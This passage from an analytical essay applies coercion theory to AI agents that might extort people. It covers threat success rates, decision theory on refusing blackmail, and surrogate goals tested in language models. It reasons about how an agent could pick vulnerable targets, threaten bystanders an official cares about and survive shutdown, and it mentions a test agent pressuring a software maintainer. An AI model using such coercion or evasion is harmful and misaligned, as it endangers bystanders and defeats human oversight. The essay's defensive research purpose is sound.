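He illustrates the argument with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted Finnish territory to protect Leningrad from a possible German attack. At one point his negotiators pointed to a map and repeatedly asked whether Finland might give up a particular island, hoping to learn how much Finland would tolerate. Finland refused the Soviet demands even though it was far weaker, and the Soviet Union invaded. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in a war Stalin had expected to win easily.

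Targets don't always gain by standing firm. Treisman (2004) argues in *Rational Appeasement* that a state with limited resources may need to give in to one challenger to deter the others. In his models, appeasement is the only stable outcome when fighting would drain enough of the state's resources. A hospital or small company threatened by a powerful AI agent might reason the same way, particularly if resisting would use up the resources it needed to defend itself against others.

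#### Harm and later demands in the decision rule

A coercer's greater strength raises H, the harm to bystanders in the rule for when a target gives in, but it may also raise F, the expected loss from later demands. Whether greater strength helps the coercer depends on how much the target thinks conceding would reduce the chance of harm.

The next table starts from the earlier values, where the target loses 2 by meeting the demand and values resisting at 1. It assumes that F rises by 3 for every extra 10 of threatened harm. The believed coercer's target thinks conceding would cut the chance of harm by 90 percentage points, and the doubted coercer's target thinks it would do so by only 10.

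| Threatened harm (H) | Pressure from a believed coercer | Pressure from a doubted coercer | Later demands (F) | Total cost of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 40 | 36 | 4 | 10 | 13 |

More power always helps a coercer the target believes, but it hurts one the target doubts, because the target's fear of later demands grows faster than the pressure to concede. With these numbers, extra power helps only if conceding would reduce the chance of harm by more than 30 percentage points.

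The result therefore depends heavily on whether people believe the agent's promises of restraint. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power itself makes such promises less believable. If so, an AI agent could move from the believed column toward the doubted one as it became more capable. A binding device that ruled out later demands would keep F low and let the agent benefit from its strength.

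### What success rates leave out

Strong states may fail more often because they choose harder cases. A weak state risks disaster by threatening a stronger one, so it will usually make a threat only when it is confident of success. In Sechser's data, states that spent less on their military than their target made just 47 of the 210 threats. Strong states may also get easy concessions without an explicit threat, which would leave mainly difficult disputes in the data. Such selection would make power look less useful than it is.

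Some threats also fail because the coercer doesn't want them to succeed. Sechser includes threats by leaders who may have meant to attack whatever the target did, or who made harsh demands hoping for a refusal that would justify a war. He keeps these cases because the target often couldn't tell the coercer's intent at the time. Strong states can use threats as pretexts more easily than weak ones, since they are more likely to win the war that follows.

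The size of the demand matters too. Cebul and his coauthors cite Art and Cronin (2003), who reviewed 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy and found no complete successes. The article's examples include American pressure on North Korea to abandon nuclear weapons and on Iraq to give up its conquest of Kuwait. Few militant groups could even attempt demands this large, so the American failures don't prove that a powerful coercer would fail to get something small.

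Finally, a strong state can often take by force what its target refuses to give up. Iraq ignored the American threat in 1990, and the United States and its allies then drove its army out of Kuwait. Sechser counts the threat as a failure, although the United States got what it had demanded. The Soviet Union likewise took more territory from Finland in war than it had originally demanded.

These replies explain much of why weak states appear to do better, and it would be a mistake to conclude that power harms a coercer. They do less to explain the bombing results. Horowitz and Reiter found that one kind of strength, the ability to exploit an enemy's military weakness, made success more likely, while greater civilian vulnerability made no difference. If difficult cases were hiding the benefits of power in general, it is unclear why they would hide the effect of civilian vulnerability but not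 that of military weakness.

Interstate threats still differ from the threats an AI agent might make. In most of Sechser's cases, the target feared losing a war as well as the suffering of its civilians. He notes that his model leaves out third parties and may fit terrorists badly, because groups such as al-Qaeda have no chance of winning a conventional war. An AI agent operating only through software might have no army either.

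### Which abilities would matter for an AI agent

An AI agent could be stronger than militants in several ways, not all of which would help it coerce people. The most obvious advantage is the ability to do harm on a larger scale, but the history of bombing gives the least reason to expect that one to help. Air forces killed civilians on a scale no terrorist group could match and still rarely made governments concede.

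Precision might help more if it meant choosing bystanders whom the coerced official cares about. A bomber can hit a particular building, but that doesn't make the enemy's leaders care about the people inside. An AI agent that knew whom an official cared about could threaten one of those people, who would have a high weight (w in the rule). Pape's finding about precision weapons doesn't cover this, because those weapons improved the aim of bombs, not the coercer's knowledge of the people being coerced. Kidnappers already exploit the bond between parents and children, which is one reason their threats are closer than air campaigns to what such an agent could do.

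Bombing campaigns often lasted months or years, long enough for societies to adapt. An AI agent that acted faster would give its target less time to find a defense or build support for refusing. But the target would also have less time to verify the threat or organize a concession, and a government might be unable to pass a law or move an army by the deadline. Sechser found that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their options open.

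If militants failed because governments hunted them, an AI agent that could survive retaliation would avoid that problem. But if the target couldn't find the agent or shut it down, the danger would continue whether the target refused or conceded. The agent would also lose little when a threat failed, which in Sechser's model leads the stronger coercer to make bold demands. It might therefore make frequent threats, many of which would fail.

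Militants also depend on people who supply money, shelter and recruits. An AI agent that needed no supporters could keep going after an atrocity that would have driven away a militant group's backers. The agent would also have no moderate backers whom the target could satisfy instead.

The evidence from 2026 covers little of this. The agent that pressured a software maintainer in the AI Security Institute's July test had no human help, but it failed, and the institute quickly cut its agents off. Neither that test nor the experiments on influence between agents measured how much harm an agent could do if it tried, or whether it could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

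### Between too weak and strong enough to take

An AI agent may need to coerce people only in a middle range of ability. Its target can ignore it if it is too weak, and a strong enough agent can take what it wants whether or not anyone believes its threats or promises. Goldstein makes a similar point about bargaining when he limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power.

The lower end of the range depends on trust as well as strength. With the values used earlier, and F held at 1, a coercer has to threaten a harm of about 4.5 before the target gives in if the target believes its promises, and more than 40 if the target doubts them. An agent that could get targets to believe its promises would therefore become dangerous at a much lower level of ability.

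The upper end is less clear, because even a coercer that can use force may prefer to threaten first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants something worth 10 and would lose 3 by taking it by force, for a net gain of 7. If threatening uses up nothing and works 60 percent of the time, and the agent can still use force after a refusal, it gains 8.8 on average by threatening first. States often behave this way. More than three-quarters of the threats in Sechser's data came from coercers that outspent their targets. But the data leave out attacks that came without a demand, so we can't tell from them how often strong states took what they wanted without threatening first.

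Threatening first makes less sense if the warning lets the target protect itself. If the target could use the warning to block any later use of force, the agent would gain only 6 on average by threatening and would do better to take the thing without notice. A warned owner could probably protect much of what an AI agent could take through software, by disconnecting the system or moving the money elsewhere.

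An AI agent might steal money or computing power, but it can't steal a court ruling, a change in the law or a company's continued cooperation, because those require particular people to act. However capable the agent became, it would still need to persuade, pay or coerce those people, unless it could replace them or convincingly forge their decisions.

The range also varies by target. An agent too weak to sway a national government might still be strong enough to frighten a small hospital. Militants who wanted independence had to confront the one government that could grant it, whereas an agent that wanted only money or computing power could threaten whichever owner was least able to refuse.

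## Whether targets could make themselves not worth threatening

An AI agent looking for the owner least able to refuse would pass over any owner it knew would never give in. According to the target view, capable targets could make sure agents knew this about them before anyone threatened them.

### Committing first to refuse

In the threat game used earlier, the coercer gains 4 from a concession and loses 1 if it carries out the threat, so it has no reason to threaten a target that it can see is already bound to refuse.

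Some coercers may threaten anyway, and the target then loses 10 instead of the 4 it would have lost by conceding. Refusing is still the better policy if every coercer would threaten a target that always conceded and fewer than 40 percent would threaten one that always refused.

The target doesn't have to refuse every time. This coercer breaks even when one threat in five succeeds, so a target known to concede 15 percent of the time would also deter it, and would spare some of the bystanders if a threat came anyway. But the target would have to choose those cases at random, because if it conceded only when children were in danger, coercers would threaten children. The target must also concede less often if the coercer loses little by harming people. An AI agent that lost 0.1 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat would come out ahead whenever more than about 2 percent of its threats succeeded,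 so only a target that almost never conceded could deter it.

### Whether a rational agent would refuse

Some decision theorists think a rational agent could refuse threats even with nothing external binding it to refuse. Their best-known proposal is functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. An agent following FDT chooses as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in the minds of those who predict it.

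The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, describes a case in which Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmail. If Donald refuses and exposes her, both of them suffer. Once she has made the threat, paying is better for Donald than exposure, so he should pay according to causal decision theory. According to FDT, he should refuse. If Stormy can predict his choice, she will blackmail him if he follows causal decision theory but has no reason to if he follows FDT.

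One objection is that refusing can't undo a threat that has already been made. Donald would do best if Stormy expected him to refuse and he then paid when she threatened him anyway. A contributor to the discussion *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* replies that Donald can't do this, because someone who would break a commitment under pressure never made it, and the blackmailer will notice. Critics can accept this and still think that paying is rational once the threat has come, and that people are sometimes better off being irrational.

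*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as stuck and suggests treating FDT as a theory about commitment. That seems enough here, because a developer decides how an AI agent will respond to threats before anyone threatens it. Both sides can therefore agree that the developer should build an agent that refuses, provided that coercers can predict its behavior and would be deterred by it.

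The second condition may fail. *Iran and FDT* calls Iran the closest real example of a state that never gives in, and argues that its position is much worse than it could be. Iran is only one country and has many other problems, so it can't settle the question, but its case suggests that opponents may punish a refuser instead of leaving it alone. Baumann argues in his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk that a commitment to refuse reduces what coercers can gain in the future, so they may hurt those who commit in order to discourage others from doing the same.

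Similar reasoning might stop some AI agents from making threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that an agent with an updateless decision theory chooses its policy as if it didn't yet know which situation it would be in. From that position, it could as easily turn out to be the target as the coercer, so it might reject extortion even when extortion would benefit it. This reasoning holds only if the agent's choice is closely enough linked to the choices of other possible coercers, and nobody knows whether real AI agents would reason this way.

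### Coercers who moved first or never looked

A commitment to refuse does not protect a target from a coercer that had already committed to carrying out its threat. A defender of functional decision theory (FDT) would say that the coercer made that commitment only because it expected the target to give in. That is a good answer if the coercer studied this particular target, but the coercer may simply have threatened everyone.

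*Research priorities for preventing threats* points out in a footnote that if both sides could predict each other perfectly, no threat would need to be carried out. But a coercer that can't read its target's policy, or has chosen not to, has only a general idea of how often targets concede.

Suppose such a coercer could threaten 100 hospitals, 30 of which would give in. It would gain 120 from those 30 and lose 70 on the others, so it would threaten all of them. Patients at the 70 other hospitals would suffer even if those hospitals had firmly committed to refusing. If only 15 hospitals would give in, the coercer would lose 25 overall and would have no reason to threaten any of them. One hospital's refusal therefore mostly protects other hospitals. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares defenses against extortion to a public good, which everyone wants but is tempted to leave others to provide.

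But a coercer that chooses not to look gains only 50, when it could gain 120 by telling the hospitals apart and threatening only the 30. Choosing not to look makes sense only if it persuades enough of the others to abandon their policy. A coercer that can't read policies doesn't have this choice, and that may be the more common case, for the reasons given earlier about opaque AI systems.

### Telling a threat from an offer

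A target that refuses threats but wants to keep trading has to tell threats from offers of trade. Comparing the payoffs of agreeing and refusing isn't enough, because the target does better by agreeing in both cases. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* compares the target's outcomes with the *default*, meaning what would have happened if the other party had never made its proposal. Blackmail leaves the target worse off than the default whichever option it picks, while trade leaves it better off.

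Suppose a company will stop sending medicine to a hospital unless the hospital pays its bill. Patients may suffer if the hospital refuses, but this is trade, because the company would not have supplied the medicine for free. Someone who blocks the deliveries and demands the same sum to stop is making a threat. If the hospital's agent refused both demands as extortion, the hospital would run out of medicine.

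Targets often can't tell what would have happened without the demand. A data center operator might plan to close a site to save money and offer to keep it open for a fee, knowing that a clinic depends on it. To tell this offer from a threat, the clinic would have to know whether the operator would otherwise have closed the site. An AI coercer might even change its own goals until it wanted the harm for its own sake, then describe its demand as compensation for giving up something it wanted. A target that accepted such claims would reward this trick, but one that always rejected them would turn down some honest offers.

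### Surrogate goals

All these difficulties matter most when a refusal fails and the coercer carries out its threat. Surrogate goals address that outcome directly. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named them in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care just as strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If a coercer threatens to make the sphere and does so when she refuses, Alice is still alive.

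The same idea could protect bystanders. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent handle outside demands, and a coercer might threaten the hospital's patients to get money.

1. The hospital picks a harmless act that would cost the coercer as much as harming the patients, such as burning some of its own money.
2. It builds the agent to care about preventing that act exactly as much as it cares about preventing harm to the patients.
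3. It lets potential coercers verify this.
4. A coercer threatens to burn its money unless the hospital pays.
5. The agent gives in as often as it would have before. If it refuses, the coercer burns the money and the patients are safe.

With the numbers from the threat game, suppose the agent gives in to 70 threats out of 100.

| Over 100 threats | Threats to patients | Threats to burn money |
|---|---|---|
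| Hospital's loss from concessions | 280 | 280 |
| Hospital's loss from harm to patients | 300 | 0 |
| Coercer's gain after costs | 250 | 250 |

The coercer does equally well either way, so it has no reason to object. A surrogate goal removes only the harm that follows a refusal. It doesn't prevent extortion, and the hospital still loses 280.

#### When a coercer would accept the substitute

In this example the coercer is indifferent between the two threats, so it might still threaten the patients. To discourage this, the hospital could make its agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against patients, or slightly more willing to give in to the substitute threat.

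A slight preference may not be enough if the coercer has private information. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a coercer that knows better than its target how much it would lose by carrying out each threat. Suppose the coercer would lose only 0.5 by harming the patients, not 1 as the hospital believes. It will keep threatening the patients unless the agent gives in to the substitute threat more than 73 percent of the time. At 75 percent, the hospital would make five more concessions per hundred threats and lose 20 by doing so. That loss is small compared with the harm avoided, but the hospital doesn't know how large an inducement it needs to offer.

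Law and public anger can make the substitute too attractive to coercers, because harming patients is a serious crime and burning one's own money may not be. If fear of punishment triples the coercer's loss from harming patients, from 1 to 3, a substitute with a loss of only 1 makes extortion safer, and people who would never have threatened a patient might try it. The hospital should then choose a substitute that also carries a loss of 3 for the coercer.

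The coercer must also believe that the target has the surrogate goal. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a conflict between making the goal believable and keeping it harmless. People infer what an agent cares about from what it does, so an agent that never mentioned money-burning would seem not to care about it, while one that spent money campaigning against it would be convincing but wasteful. Owners could avoid this conflict if outsiders could reliably inspect an AI system's goals, but inspection faces the problems described earlier.

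Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, objected that once the agent truly cares about preventing platinum spheres, threats to make them are a real danger, so it may want to add another surrogate goal or remove the first. Baumann thinks the agent could commit to not changing its goals again, or could have a decision theory under which it acts as if it had the surrogate goal.

#### Agreements that both sides sign

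Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies versions in which the players make binding agreements with each other.

In one of their examples, two players face a form of the game of Chicken in which each loses 9 if both dare. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead, and to let the answers determine what they do and what one pays the other. If both write "dare", each now loses only 2. Every other combination is at least as good for both as before, and each player's incentives keep the same proportions, so neither has a reason to write a different choice from the one they would have made in the original game. In randomly generated games,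 allowing payments between the players made such improvements much more common and larger.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* reaches a similar result through renegotiation. Each program computes the outcome the two would reach by default. If that outcome is wasteful, they switch to one that is better for at least one of them and worse for neither.

A coercer could benefit from these arrangements too, since it would avoid the burden of carrying out its threat. But "safe" means safe for the players, who don't include bystanders. Bystanders benefit if the new outcome happens to spare them, and a target that cares about them should insist that it does.

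### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, from April 2026, describes the first experiments on the idea. Oesterheld and his coauthors wanted language models to react to a threat to burn money the same way they would react to a threat to spend that money on hurting the user. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumors about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading them. The researchers gave each scenario to a model 20 times to estimate how often it would give in.

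They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it. The second fine-tuned a model on examples in which it answered surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones. The third used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The fourth added training for the translation step.

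| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Average change in other decisions about burning money |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | A little over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. A good surrogate goal should not change the model's behavior in these scenarios. The three-step method came closest to this, because a model that detects no surrogate threat handles the request as usual. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it had no such effect on GPT-4. The other methods had little or no effect on general ability.

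Another advantage of the three-step method is that the model deciding whether to give in sees only the translated threat, so it can't reason that burning money would hurt nobody and that it may as well refuse. If an agent did reason that way, the surrogate threat would work poorly on it, and coercers would go back to the original threat.

These results show that developers can install the behavior fairly precisely, even in models from 2023 and 2024. No coercer took part and chose what to threaten, so the results don't show whether the behavior would deflect threats. The models also had only two options, to give in or not. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

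#### What the models did without a surrogate goal

In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, so the experiments can't show how often a model would concede without those instructions. The results suggest that an operator's instructions can change a model's policy a good deal, so a coercer that knew which model it faced would still not know whether that model would refuse.

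The instructions also told the models to work only for the user and disregard what other people wanted. A bystander therefore mattered only as far as the user would care, as in a sample threat where a kidnapper holds a parent's child. How much weight models give to strangers under threat is a separate question. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, reviewing agents mostly set such threats aside, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote in 13 percent of its rejections that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. That is close to stating a policy of refusal, but much weaker than committing to one.

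There is little other research on how models handle threats. Samancioglu (2025) analyzed 3,390 responses from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini under various kinds of threat, and found that threats made some answers worse and others considerably better. The study concerns the quality of the answers, not whether a model would hand something over when threatened. A forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond examines how language models distinguish threats from offers, which any agent would need to do to refuse threats but accept offers.

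### When bystanders pay for a refusal

An owner could build an AI agent that is indifferent to bystanders, so that threatening them wouldn't influence it. But the agent might then harm people carelessly in its ordinary work. A safer agent would give bystanders' welfare its normal weight except when someone threatens them to influence the agent, though it would need a reliable way to recognize such threats. And if the owner still cares about the bystanders and can overrule the agent, the coercer will send its demand to the owner.

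Surrogate goals also work less well when the threat is against bystanders. In Baumann's original post, Alice's relatives don't want her to die either, so a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a platinum sphere affects only Alice. Likewise, a threat to shoppers frightens their families, voters and officials. If the coercer is counting on that public pressure, threatening to burn money, which the AI agent dislikes, is no substitute. Oesterheld and his coauthors say that their approach does not yet solve interactions that draw in a third party. Surrogate goals are most promising where the pressure works through the target's own sympathy and nobody else needs to know about the threat.

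#### Whether a target that cares can commit

The more a target cares about the bystanders, the harder it is to keep a commitment to refuse. In the threat game, the target would lose 10 by refusing and 4 by conceding, so it will keep its commitment only if breaking it would lose it more than 6 in something else, such as reputation. If it cared three times as much about the same bystanders, refusing would lose it 30, and that other loss would have to be more than 26. A coercer that can choose its bystanders will look for ones the target cares about enough to give in. Several governments promised not to pay ransoms and then paid, presumably because a particular hostage mattered more to them than the policy did.

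A public promise helps most when a concession would also be public. If a director can pay quietly, breaking the promise may do them very little harm. *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests making it impossible, or at least harder, to hand over resources under extortion, for instance by checking whether someone is under threat before approving a payment. A director who can't release the money has no decision for a threat to influence. But such a check gives the victim a reason to hide the threat from the police, and it does nothing about demands for a vote, a signature or silence.

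An AI agent with a fixed policy of refusing coercers' demands could be more reliable than an anxious official, since it need not relent when it learns a victim's name. But many owners would be right to hesitate before adopting such a policy, because it would hold only if they gave up the power to intervene, even when the threat was real and the demand was trivial.

#### Whether it should

Refusing every demand can benefit the target but put bystanders at greater risk. Suppose 100 coercers are considering a threat. If the target always concedes, all 100 make one, and 5 break their promise and harm the bystanders. If it always refuses, 90 make no threat, but the other 10 make threats and carry them out.

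| | Always concede | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 100 | 10 |
| Cases in which bystanders suffer | 5 | 10 |
| Target's total loss | 450 | 100 |

Refusing cuts the target's loss by more than three-quarters but doubles the number of cases in which bystanders suffer. The target counts their suffering as a loss of its own, but it would still prefer to refuse unless 45 or more of the coercers went ahead. Refusing would be better for the bystanders only if fewer than 5 went ahead.

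Concessions may also attract new coercers. If always conceding brought 300 threats instead of 100, and the same share of promises failed, bystanders would suffer in 15 cases and refusal would be better for them too. So the case for refusing on their behalf depends on how many threats each concession attracts and how many coercers ignore a known refuser. Both are hard to measure. American and British hostages, whose governments refused concessions, died at high rates, but there is no record of any kidnappings the policy prevented.

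Even if refusal lowers the total number of victims, it matters who they are. Citizens who might all be kidnapped could reasonably support a ban on ransoms that made each of them safer, although some would die because of it. Patients, foreigners or simulated people may never have had a say, and may belong to a group that bears most of the risk while others get the protection. A company that refuses on principle also saves money, so it should question whether principle is its real motive. It could at least spend the savings on protecting the people it has put at risk.

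Whether a target should refuse also depends on the demand. If a concession would let an AI agent endanger far more people than the original threat did, refusing would protect more bystanders than it put at risk. The case for refusing is much weaker when the agent wants a small sum, can do little with it, and seems likely to keep its promise.

If other agents retaliate only when a threat harms something they value, they will ignore threats against bystanders few people care about, such as simulated minds. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that general disapproval of extortion, whatever it threatens, would also protect targets with unusual values. The people or AI systems in danger would then not need powerful allies.

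Targets can avoid part of the dilemma by reducing the harm a coercer could do. A hospital with working backups and a way to move its patients can refuse demands with much less risk to those patients, and these measures protect them whether or not the coercer has read the hospital's policy.
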